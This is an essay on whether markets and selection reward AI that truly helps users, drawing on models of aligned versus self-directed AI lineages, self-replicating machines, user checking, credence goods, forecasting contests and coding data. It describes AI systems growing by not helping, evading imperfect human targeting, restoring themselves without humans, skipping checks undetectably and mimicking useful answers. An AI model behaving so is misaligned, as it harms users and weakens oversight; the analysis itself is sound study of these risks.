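Pass-through is the share of a user's gain that returns to the AI system as revenue, use or copies. A desert plant keeps all of its gain from sensing rain, so its pass-through is 1.

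Suppose a developer could make its assistant double-check every tax answer. The checks would save each client another $400 a year and cost the developer $30 per client. If 10% of the savings reach the developer as pass-through, it gets $40 and the checks help the assistant grow. If pass-through is 5%, the developer gets $20, and a rival that skips the checks will grow faster, even though the checks save clients about 13 times what they cost.

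For consumers, pass-through seems to be low. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They estimated that the average user gets $124.50 of value a month beyond what they pay, or $172.3 billion a year for all American adults who use the tools. The main chatbot companies earned about $14.2 billion from consumers worldwide in 2025. Even if all of that had come from Americans, it would have been only about 8% of the total value. Three quarters of those surveyed paid nothing.

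These figures are rough because the offers were hypothetical, half of the users would have accepted about $11, and the revenue figure leaves out business customers. Users who don't pay can also help a system spread, for instance by making it attractive to investors. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the yearly surplus at $183 billion by July 2026, although the average value per user had slipped slightly since March. But low pass-through would be normal for a new technology. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports economist William Nordhaus's estimate that American innovators have captured only about 2.2% of the surplus from their innovations since the Second World War.

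AI as a whole can grow quickly even if it gets back only a small share of a large gain to users. But selection among assistants depends on whether a better assistant gets more back than a worse one. The survey didn't measure this, because it asked about giving up every AI tool at once. Someone who would want $124 to do without AI for a month might switch from one assistant to another without being paid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI, and people who used several tools didn't value it more than people who used one. They suggest that typical users may find the tools easy to substitute for each other.

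### Benefits that every rival shares

A return that goes to AI in general can't favour the system that earned it, even if the return is high. Suppose assistants A and B each have 1,000 customers and would each grow by 10% a year. A starts giving better advice. Its customers become richer and spend more on AI of every kind, which adds 5 percentage points to the growth of both products. Providing the better advice lowers A's growth by 2 percentage points.

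A now grows by 13% a year and B by 15%. A grows faster than it did before it helped anyone, but its share of customers falls from 50% to 49.6% in the first year and to about 41% after twenty years. In Price's equation, the 5 points raise average fitness but leave the difference between A and B unchanged, so only the 2 points that A alone gives up affect the covariance between helping and growth.

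Biologists know this problem from gut bacteria. Sharp and Foster (2022), in *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes*, show why depending on a host's health isn't enough to make bacteria evolve to help it, for example by making a vitamin. If ten strains share a host and only one helps, the other nine get the same healthier host without using energy to make the vitamin. The helpful strain tends to lose ground, and it loses more the longer the strains compete within one host. They can compete for many generations, because bacteria can reproduce within hours while a human generation takes about 30 years.

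In the model, cooperation recovers if the host can favour the strains that help it, as an immune system can. Having many bacterial generations within one host then strengthens cooperation, because the host selects in each one. This works as long as bacteria can't stop helping while keeping the trait the host monitors. Genomic data fit this idea. Bacteria that live in animals tend to have lost their flagella, the swimming tails that immune systems detect, and to have kept making butyrate, which benefits the host.

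### Helping as insurance

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when people can have the same effect on AI. Their model consists of AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power running one copy of an AI model. Instances with the same inherited policy form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes a few months to a year.

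In each generation, an instance is either aligned or self-directed. An aligned instance provides a service to humans, which uses up a fraction c of the resources it could have used to replicate. A self-directed instance uses all of its resources to replicate. Each lineage passes on a policy, which is the probability f that an instance takes the aligned action, so a share f of its instances are aligned at any time.

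Most generations are normal, but with probability p a shock hits all instances together. Instances share weights, data centres and power supplies, so one failure can disable many of them. As an example of how many instances can run at once, Lo and Zhao cite the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI had working on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. After a shock, instances survive only if humans restore them or the lineage can restore itself.

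Humans can help AI systems by restoring them after a shock and by rewarding them in normal times with data, hardware or capital. The targeting accuracy s is the probability that humans support an instance that helped, and also the probability that they withhold support from one that did not. If s is 1/2, humans support both kinds equally often, and if s is 1, they support every instance that helped and no others.

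The table shows how many instances each instance leaves on average in the next generation.

| | Shock (probability p) | Normal generation (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | s h_H + h_A | m(1 − c + sB) |
| Self-directed | (1 − s)h_H + h_A | m(1 + (1 − s)B) |

Here m is the number of offspring a self-directed instance normally has, and B is the reward in normal times, as a fraction of m. Human restoration adds h_H offspring after a shock, and the lineage's own restoration adds h_A.

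A lineage's long-run growth rate is, as for the desert plants, the average logarithm of its growth factor:

g(f) = p log[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f r h_H] + (1 − p) log{m[1 + (1 − s)B + f(rB − c)]}

The symbol r stands for 2s − 1, the difference between an aligned instance's chance of support and a self-directed one's. It ranges from 0, when humans can't tell the two kinds of instance apart, to 1, when they always can.

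### What selection favours in the model

Lo and Zhao's first theorem gives the value of f that maximizes growth. When s is 1/2, that value is zero. Aligned instances then bear the burden of providing the service but get nothing that the others don't also get, no matter how much they have helped people.

If rB is at least c, the best share is 100%. In normal times, the additional reward for helping at least equals its cost, and after a shock the aligned instances also have a better chance of restoration. This condition resembles Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. A gene for helping spreads if relatedness times the benefit to the recipient exceeds the cost to the helper. Relatedness measures how reliably the benefit reaches others who carry the same gene, just as targeting here measures how reliably human support reaches the instances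 that help.

The benefit in Hamilton's rule is what the recipient of the help gains, whereas in Lo and Zhao's rule it is what humans give back. The amount that people gain from the service doesn't appear in Lo and Zhao's theorem, so a cure for a disease and a restaurant recommendation would have the same effect on selection if people rewarded them equally.

We can add pass-through to the rule by assuming that users who reward a system give it a fixed share φ of their gain G. The reward B is then φG, and the condition for full alignment becomes:

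r φ G ≥ c

If helping uses 10% of an instance's resources, pass-through is 8% and targeting accuracy is 75%, the user's gain has to be at least 2.5 times the instance's entire normal yield. At 95% accuracy, it has to be at least about 1.4 times that yield. Good targeting can partly make up for low pass-through, but if either is zero, no gain to the user is large enough.

When rewards are too small to cover the cost, some alignment can still pay as insurance. Provided that s is above 1/2, the best share is:

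f* = p[1 + (1 − s)B]/(c − rB) − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the best share is 0 or 1. Lo and Zhao name its three terms:

- **Hedge.** Aligned instances are more likely to survive a shock. This is worth more when shocks are frequent and helping is cheap.
- **Leakage.** Humans restore some self-directed instances by mistake, so a lineage gets part of the protection without helping.
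- **Substitution.** A lineage that can restore itself has less need of human restoration.

The hedge is a form of bet-hedging, with aligned instances in the role of the seeds that stay dormant.

### A case without rewards

Suppose humans give no rewards in normal times, a shock occurs in a fraction p = 2% of generations, and helping uses a fraction c = 10% of an instance's resources. If targeting is perfect and AI can't restore itself, only aligned instances survive a shock. When a fraction f of instances is aligned, the growth rate, leaving out constants, is p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − cf). It is highest when p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), which gives f = p/c, or 20%.

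Over 50 generations with one shock, a fully self-directed lineage goes extinct in the shock. A lineage with 20% aligned instances grows by 2% less than the self-directed one in each normal generation and loses four fifths of its instances in the shock. A fully aligned lineage loses nothing in the shock but grows by 10% less than the self-directed one in each normal generation, so it ends up with about a thirteenth as many instances as the mixed lineage.

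With worse targeting or some self-restoration, the best share falls quickly:

| Targeting accuracy | AI can't restore itself | Self-restoration is 10% of human restoration | Self-restoration is 20% of human restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AI can depend heavily on people without selection favouring AI that helps them. If targeting accuracy is below about 86%, selection favours no alignment, even when the AI depends entirely on humans. With perfect targeting, selection still favours no alignment once the AI's own restoration reaches about a fifth of what humans provide.

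Small regular rewards have a much larger effect than restoration after rare disasters. With a targeting accuracy of 95% and no self-restoration, a reward of 5% of normal yield raises the best share from 15% to 31%, and a reward of 9% raises it to 100%.

Lo and Zhao's model covers any service to humans that takes resources to provide. Their own examples are public health and infrastructure maintenance, so applying the results to information is an inference. Some information may take few resources to provide. If a correct answer takes an instance only 2% more resources than a careless one, and everything else is as above, selection favours some alignment whenever targeting accuracy is over about 66%. But information can be hard to judge, which lowers targeting accuracy.

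### How the incentive can disappear

Lo and Zhao also let the conditions for alignment change over time. In one version of the model, a lineage can use part of its yield to restore itself. Helping humans and investing in self-restoration then both protect it against shocks, and selection favours whichever gives more protection per unit of yield. If helping takes 10% of an instance's resources, targeting accuracy is 95% and human restoration is worth one offspring, each unit of yield used for helping provides nine units of restoration. Once a unit invested in self-restoration provides more than nine, the best aligned share drops straight to zero. With shocks in 2% of generations, the lineage gives up about 1.5% of its yield for protection both before and after the switch, but afterwards none of it goes to helping humans.

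Alignment can also disappear without any new technology if a growing number of AI instances has to share a fixed amount of human help. Suppose targeting is perfect and a lineage's own restoration starts at 5% of what humans provide per instance. The best aligned share is then 15%. When the AI population has doubled, each instance gets half as much human restoration and the share falls to 10%. When the population has quadrupled, the share is almost zero. The loss can last if AI can keep growing without human help. If it can't, shocks eventually reduce its numbers, human help per instance rises and alignment can return.

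This result holds only if people have a limited amount of help to divide. Lo and Zhao assume elsewhere in the paper that restoration can work like a software patch, which repairs a million copies as easily as one. The attention people need to judge individual answers is scarcer, so dilution seems more likely to weaken targeting than to weaken repair.

People can also stop targeting their support. Judging AI systems takes effort, and if the resulting improvement benefits everyone, those who make the effort do worse than those who don't. In Lo and Zhao's model, some humans make the effort to target their support, while others support AI systems at random. If both groups benefit equally from aligned AI, the first group shrinks until nobody targets their support and selection no longer favours alignment.

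Targeting can survive if the people who do it keep some of the benefit, but only if there are enough of them. In the case without rewards, overall accuracy has to exceed 86%. Even if the people who target never make a mistake, at least 71% of the population must target before the first aligned instance produces a net benefit. Below that level, there is no benefit for anyone to keep. An accounting firm that carefully tests its assistants and cancels the bad ones would therefore have little effect on which assistants spread if most other firms renewed automatically.

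Lo and Zhao treat targeting as a trait that people inherit, so these changes would take human generations. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, model a faster process, in which users copy whatever works for other users. Developers choose between safe AI, which costs more to make, and unsafe AI, which may bring a penalty. Some users always adopt a product, some never do, and others check how it behaves, which takes effort, and stop using it if it is unsafe.

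Suppose a developer earns 1 in each period that a user has its product, and the relationship can last ten periods. Safety costs 0.3 per period, and the penalty for unsafe AI is 0.1 per period. If users never check whether the AI is safe, the developer earns 0.9 per period from unsafe AI and 0.7 from safe AI. If users check, they leave unsafe AI after one period, so the developer earns an average of only 0.09 per period from it, compared with 0.7 from safe AI. But once all AI is safe, users who don't check get the same product with less effort, so others copy them. When more than about three quarters of users have stopped checking, unsafe AI is again more profitable.

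Users who check in this model get the full benefit of their own checking, but checking still dies out because its success makes it look unnecessary. Sharp and Foster find the same pattern in hosts and their bacteria. If no new strains arrive, host control makes all the bacteria cooperative. Control then no longer benefits the hosts, so they lose it and cooperation collapses. Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe and widely used AI requires penalties larger than the cost of safety, as well as users who are able to check at least occasionally. Lo and Zhao add that very strong penalties can favour systems that only appear to help.

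### Machines that make machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, get a bleaker result from a model of an economy in which machines run production. Each machine consists of hardware and the software that controls it. When a firm supplies a machine with electricity, its first h units of output are new machines and the rest are goods for people. It copies its own software onto every machine it makes. In the efficient economy, h is 1, so each machine replaces itself once and uses the remaining power to make goods.

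Now suppose a copying error produces a few machines that make 1.01 copies each. Whether they spread depends on what buyers can see.

If buyers fully understand the software, they can pay a different price for each type of machine. Ely and Szentes show that an efficient and stable economy is then possible, for example if machines that make more than one copy are worth nothing on the market. A firm running such a machine would be using electricity to make worthless copies, so it cuts the power, and the machine doesn't spread. Transparency alone isn't enough, because if all machines happened to sell for the same price, firms would have no reason to cut the power, and the faulty ones would spread anyway.

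If buyers know nothing about the software, all machines have the same price and get the same amount of electricity. The faulty machines gain 1% on the others in every generation. The only stable outcome is an economy in which machines produce nothing but machines and people have nothing to consume.

Machines that make slightly more copies than normal can spread even when buyers know almost exactly how many copies each machine made. Suppose buyers see this number with an error of up to 0.1 in either direction, and the chance of an error falls steadily to zero at that limit. A normal machine can then appear to have made up to 1.1 copies. Suppose buyers scrap every machine that appears to have made more than that. They scrap 12.5% of machines that make 1.05 copies, so this type leaves an average of 1.05 × 0.875 = 0.92 copies and dies out. They scrap only 0.5% of machines that make 1.01 copies,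 so this type leaves an average of 1.01 × 0.995 = 1.005 copies and spreads.

More precise measurement doesn't solve the problem, because a smaller fault can still go undetected. Making a fault ten times smaller makes its advantage ten times smaller, but its chance of being detected a hundred times smaller. Ely and Szentes prove that, unless transparency is perfect, some small fault can always invade the efficient economy. The only stable outcome is again the one without consumption.

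In Lo and Zhao's model, by contrast, a targeting accuracy of 90% can be enough. The results differ because their instances either help or don't, and humans can tell the two apart equally well however much an instance gives up to help. In Ely and Szentes's model, a system can be very slightly worse than the others, and the smallest faults are the hardest to see. Information quality could decline in either way. Customers may catch an assistant that never checks its answers. But an assistant that skips one more check in a thousand with each new version could lose most of its accuracy without any version looking worse than the last.

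### Do the assumptions fit AI assistants?

In both models, a system grows fastest if it doesn't help people. A self-directed instance in Lo and Zhao's model earns its full yield without serving anyone, and a machine in Ely and Szentes's model spreads by making copies instead of goods. But developers of AI assistants earn money by selling help. If users can tell that one assistant is better and pay more for it, helping has no net cost, and neither model's problem arises. The models fit best where more help doesn't bring more revenue, such as extra checks on a tax answer that the client would have accepted without them.

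Lo and Zhao also assume that instances of a lineage act independently, so that a fifth of them can be aligned while the others are not. But copies of one model often behave alike. Lo and Zhao work out the extreme case, in which all instances take the same action in each generation, so the lineage can't hedge and selection favours either full alignment or none. Without rewards, full alignment then requires a targeting accuracy of at least 99.4%, whereas 86% was enough for some alignment when instances acted independently. With perfect targeting, alignment disappears once self-restoration exceeds 0.6% of human restoration, compared with 20% in the independent case.

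It is also unclear who does the targeting. After a failure at a data centre, the developer's engineers normally restore the service for all customers, whether or not it gave them good information. They have good reason to restore a profitable product even if it misleads people. Targeting accuracy would then be close to 1/2 with respect to users' interests, and the insurance motive would disappear. Users have more influence over rewards, because they decide what to pay for, and rewards are also the stronger incentive in the model. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they leave out the organisations through which most AI selection takes place.

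Nobody knows how often the shocks in the model occur. Lo and Zhao have no record of failures that destroyed every AI instance except those people restored, so they tried 400,000 combinations of assumed values, all with AI systems that couldn't restore themselves. Without rewards, selection favoured some alignment in 7.9% of the combinations. It favoured enough for humans to survive in only 2.4%, based on a simple model where aligned activity raises human population growth and self-directed activity lowers it. A reward of 20% of normal yield raised that 2.4% to 36.4%. These percentages depend on the ranges that Lo and Zhao chose and are not probabilities of real outcomes, but they suggest that insurance alone is a weak reason to expect helpful AI.

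Ely and Szentes's most striking theorem depends on the assumption that the chance of a measurement error falls smoothly, without a sudden drop at the limit. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that makes 1.01 copies would exceed the limit 5% of the time. If buyers scrapped it whenever that happened, its growth factor would fall to 0.96, and the efficient economy would survive. The theorem's assumption is reasonable because errors that fade out gradually are more realistic, but the consequences of being "almost transparent" depend on how the errors are distributed.

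Buyers in the model also see only one measurement, taken from the machine that made the one they are buying. Real buyers could pool their records, and a 1% difference that is invisible in one machine becomes fairly clear in the average of a few hundred. The theorem covers only the start of a fault's spread, while the fault is too rare to affect prices. Ely and Szentes consider only economies in which all firms use the same type of machine, so they don't show what happens when faulty machines become common and buyers start to respond.

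Another assumption in the model is that software copies itself exactly, apart from rare errors, and that firms can switch a machine off but can't correct its code. In current practice, however, developers retrain their AI systems all the time and can remove a fault that selection has favoured.

Retraining may also be much faster than selection between lineages. Lo and Zhao simulated AI populations that humans first made more aligned through penalties and rewards, then left to selection. The median time to approach the share that selection favours was between 600 and 2,200 generations, or at least 150 years if a generation takes three months. Selection is faster when people support all systems equally and helping only reduces how much a system multiplies. If a fully aligned type multiplies 5% less per generation than a self-directed one, the ratio of their populations falls to 8% of its initial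 value in 50 generations. But a developer can make an assistant more accurate in one round of training, and can drop the extra checks in the next if customers don't pay for them.

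## When users can check the result

Customers are more likely to pay for extra checks on a tax answer if they can see the difference those checks make. Users of many AI products can see such differences. They can tell whether a program runs or a forecast comes true, and a company can try several models on its own past cases before it signs a contract. People who use an assistant every day also have many chances to catch its mistakes. If customers switch products in response to what they find, targeting accuracy is high and better-informed systems gain market share. This is the strongest reason to expect markets to reward informative AI, but how far it applies depends on what buyers can find out and when.

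### Three kinds of goods

In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge before they pay, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. A shopper can see the style of a dress in the shop but has to eat canned tuna to learn how it tastes. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers may never learn, even after using them, unless they pay for more information. Their example is the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so a dishonest surgeon could remove healthy ones and still satisfy many patients.

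Most AI products have some qualities of each kind:

| Product | Visible before relying on it | Visible after use | Possibly never visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Whether the proof is valid | Whether the software fails in ways the proof didn't cover | Weaknesses that nobody has found |
| Code | Whether it passes the buyer's tests | Crashes, speed, how easy it is to change | Security holes that nobody has found |
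| Forecast | The forecaster's record | Whether the event happened | Whether 70% was the right probability |
| Medical advice | Whether it matches published guidelines | Whether the symptoms went away | Whether they would have gone away anyway |
| Companionship | Tone and personality in a trial chat | Whether the user feels better | Whether the user would have made more friends without it |

The same product can be a credence good for one buyer and an experience good for another. Suppose better medical advice raises the share of patients who recover within a week from 80% to 85%. No single patient could notice this, but a hospital could, although it would need about 900 patients given each kind of advice to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

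### Repeat purchase and reputation

Suppose a developer earns $10 on a job if its AI works carefully and $15 if the AI skips the checks. Customers who notice poor work leave for good, and all others return with probability ρ. Let d be the chance that a customer notices poor work before the next purchase. A customer then buys 1/(1 − ρ) times on average from a careful developer and 1/(1 − ρ(1 − d)) times from a careless one. Careful work is at least as profitable if:

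d ≥ (c/m) × (1 − ρ)/ρ

Here m is the profit on a careful job, $10, and c is the saving from carelessness, $5.

| Type of work | Chance that a satisfied customer returns | Chance of noticing that makes care pay |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly coding job | 98% | 1% |
| Yearly tax return | 80% | 12.5% |
| Advice on buying a home | 20% | No chance is high enough |

For weekly jobs, a 1% chance of noticing is enough because, over 52 jobs, a careless developer loses about 41% of its customers in a year. The required chance also depends on the profit margin, because a seller who makes no profit on future sales loses nothing by cheating, as Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler pointed out in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). If a price war cut the profit on a careful weekly job to $1 and carelessness still saved $5, the required chance would rise to about 10%.

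It also matters which customers notice mistakes. If 1% of customers are experts who catch every mistake and the rest catch none, a careless developer loses only the experts. In the weekly example, experts would have to make up 34% of customers before careful work was worthwhile for the developer. Experts have far more influence if they publish what they find. Even a seller whose customers buy only once can then have a reason to be careful, but if 5% of buyers notice poor work, each of them has to put off at least ten others for that to happen.

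Delay weakens both mechanisms. A client who learns of an error from a tax audit three years later has already paid 36 monthly fees, and the developer may have replaced the model several times. Any penalty the client imposes would then fall on a successor that might not make the same mistake. A developer can also put a cheaper model under a familiar name, and the old model's reputation will attract customers until enough of them notice the change.

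### Forecasting contests

A single forecast is hard to judge, since events with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. Contests solve part of this problem by publishing each forecaster's record over many questions. In the Metaculus Cup, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, people and AI systems predict the same events. The British start-up Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 contest, which covered 60 events, according to NDTV's *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition* (2025). A year later an AI system won for the first time and another came second, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

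Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов* (2026), an article by an AI agent on a Russian-language technology site, says that Mantic's system beat all 676 human entrants and that the company then raised $25 million. Bots can't win prizes in the Cup (Metaculus, 2026), so the contest offered Mantic only a reputation. Nobody outside the deal knows how much the victory influenced investors. But $25 million is more than 140 times the $175,000 that all bot makers together can win each year in Metaculus' separate AI tournaments (*FutureEval*, 2026). If the victory played even a small part in the deal, reputation brought Mantic far more money than prizes could have.

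Luck can decide such rankings. On 20 August, a bot called laertes led with 661 points and Mantic's bot was fifth with 533 (De Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Mantic's bot must have overtaken the four bots ahead of it on the questions that were still open.

Metaculus also compares bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions on Metaculus, and the professionals answered 99 of them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that over the summer the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The summer gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). With the same variation between questions, a gap that small would be statistically significant only with more than 500 times as many questions.

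Contests can still separate strong forecasters from mediocre ones. A team of all 274 summer bots did about 12 points worse than the professionals, and four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. But when the leading systems are nearly equal, a buyer can't tell from one season which is best and will probably choose on price or convenience.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion using the institute's own benchmark. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in earlier contests. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that contest questions are short-term, and says language models haven't matched Good Judgment's forecasters in an admittedly small sample of its client work. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its point about time is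 sound, because contests reward accuracy about the next few months. A forecast for 2036 is a credence good until then, because its buyer can't check it and has to hope that short-term skill carries over.

Some forecasts can never be tested. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, asks how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one election result occurs, so nobody can observe what the market would have done under the other.

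Buyers can also run their own tests. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) compared company earnings forecasts from the start-up Samaya with analysts' estimates, and Samaya won 40 times out of 50. If the two were equally good and the results independent, a score that high would occur about once in 84,000 tests. Earnings within a quarter often move together, so the real odds are less extreme, but the test is still far more informative than a sales pitch. One founder told Alexander (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026) that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Stories like this are weaker evidence because founders whose AI lost money are less likely to tell them.

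### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Proofs are the clearest case of information that users can check before relying on it. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small program called a proof checker rejects every invalid proof and makes the model try again. However clever the model becomes, users only have to trust the checker, and they don't have to understand the proof.

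*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such work used to be so slow that verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

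The checker confirms that a proof is valid, but people still have to decide whether it proves something they need. One of the new proofs covers a library for RISC-V computer chips. It shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of error. Similarly, a proof that tax software never crashes wouldn't show that it calculates the right tax.

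Easy checking also doesn't guarantee pass-through. The libraries are open source, so safer code helps everyone who uses them, including customers of Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic can gain an advantage from the project only indirectly, for instance if companies see the proofs and pay to have Claude verify their private code.

### What buyers of coding tools can see

Most AI-written code comes with tests but no proof, and its buyers see some results much sooner than others. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the team accepts). Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.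 He, Agarwal and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI with that of other developers in the same months, and estimate that AI use raised output by about 46%. The rest of the rise reflects company-wide changes, some of which AI may also have caused.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers didn't reach the goal by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes didn't rise. But the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. He et al. take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss many defects and any gradual decline in how easy the code is to maintain.

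*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and typically 8 percentage points fewer of those with traces. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed the gap, so a few very productive contributors may account for it. He and colleagues likewise found that, for the same author in the same month, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review. AI code therefore seems to go unreviewed because there is more code than reviewers can read, not because it comes from AI.

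In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked output through to release for more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The full set of AI tools raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of finished releases by only 30%. The researchers attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a launch.

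Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from at most about 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86% during 2025. They conclude that the extra apps aren't serving niche audiences better. That may go too far, because the number of apps with at least ten ratings could still have risen: 14% of 100,000 is more than 21% of 50,000. They also can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or just harder to find.

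| Quantity | Change with AI | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +180% | Developer and manager, at once |
| Merged pull requests | About doubled at one company | Manager, every month |
| Share of changes later reversed | No rise at one company | Engineering team, within weeks |
| Releases | +30% | The firm and its customers |
| Total use of new apps | No increase | App makers, within months |
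| Hidden defects and maintainability | Unknown | Future maintainers, perhaps years later |

AI most increased the quantities that managers see first. A manager who chooses tools by counting pull requests can see real gains and still overestimate what customers get.

Vendors' income can also rise much faster than their customers' output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Anthropic's Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. That is an increase by a factor of about 20, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7. Some of the difference arose because many developers had barely started using the tool in July, and $856 may be good value compared with a programmer's salary. But the company was paying for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so a model that takes a long route to an answer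 brings in more money than one that takes a short route, unless the customer notices.

### Do users move to better models?

Direct evidence that people leave less accurate models for more accurate ones is scarce, but some coding data are relevant. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on their commits levelled off while Opus 4 and 4.1 were the current models, then rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out. Demirer and colleagues also cite Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi, who found that weekly messages to AI agents in Cursor, a code editor, rose by 44% after the releases of Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with the largest response on complex tasks. When customers pay by use, such an increase brings the AI company more revenue even if no one switches from a rival.

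At He and colleagues' company, too, the share of pull requests written by AI rose fastest after Opus 4.5 appeared. But when the researchers tested a made-up release date in August 2025, they found a jump in output as large as those after the real releases. The company was expanding its use of AI throughout these months, so its data can't show what the new models contributed.

A new model can be faster or better at long tasks as well as more accurate, and none of these studies separates the effects. They make it likely that programmers use better models more, but they provide little evidence about users who can't test the answers, such as someone asking a chatbot about a rash.

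### Paying for results

Some buyers could raise pass-through by paying for outcomes instead of access or tokens. For example, a fee of 10% of each tax client's savings would cover the $30 checks that save $400 a year. But the two sides have to agree on how much the assistant saved. If they can verify only 60% of the savings, the developer gets $24 and would do better to skip the checks, unless the client raises the fee to at least 12.5%.

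Forecasts suit this kind of contract well, because the payment can be designed so that forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a buyer pays $100 minus $100 times the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who knows that the true probability is 70% expects $79 for saying so and $70 for claiming certainty. One who knows nothing and always says 50% gets $75. Being informed therefore earns an extra $4 per question, so the method works best for someone who can answer many questions cheaply, as AI can.

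When results have many causes, a buyer needs a comparison group. A hospital could assign patients at random to two advice systems and pay for the difference in recovery. But if the effect were as small as five percentage points, the hospital would need hundreds of patients per system to know whom to pay. An individual patient can't write such a contract.

Payment by outcome also strengthens the incentive to produce whatever the contract counts. An assistant that earns a share of tax savings gains from claiming doubtful deductions, unless it has to return the fee when the tax office rejects them. Suppose a shop pays $1 for each customer query its assistant resolves, and counts a query as resolved if the customer doesn't ask for a human. The assistant earns $1 whether the customer got the right answer or gave up.

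## When evaluators cannot tell useful answers from imitations

An assistant that is paid even when the customer gives up can grow by mimicry, showing the outward signs of a valuable trait without having it. Biologists have studied mimicry since the nineteenth century, and their work helps explain when it spreads and what limits it.

### Why harmless snakes wear warning colours

A cue is a feature of the world that an animal can use to guide its actions. A signal is an act or structure that evolved because it changes the behaviour of others, and it works because their response evolved too. Lachmann takes these definitions from the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper.

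A cue can turn into a signal. Suppose careful AI answers happen to cite more sources, so users begin to trust answers with citations. If developers then train their models to win users' approval, the models will cite more sources, whether or not those sources support the answers.

In Batesian mimicry, harmless species deter predators by imitating the warning signals of dangerous species. Davis Rabosky, Cox and colleagues (2016) call it a classic example of evolution by natural selection in *Coral snakes predict the evolution of mimicry across New World snakes*. *The banded colour patterns of sea snakes discourage attack by predatory fishes* explains that the harmless species gets protection without devoting substantial resources to toxins.

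Mimicry protects mimics less as they become more common, because predators then have less reason to avoid the pattern they copy. Suppose a fish gains 1 unit of fitness from eating a harmless banded snake and loses 4 from attacking a venomous one. It should avoid banded snakes as long as fewer than 80% of them are harmless. If the venom were milder and the fish lost only 1 unit, the threshold would be 50%.

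The same arithmetic applies to advice. A user who gains $100 from a sound tip and loses $25 on a worthless imitation should keep following tips until more than 80% of them are imitations. At 80%, the losses cancel the gains, so the user would do just as well with no advice.

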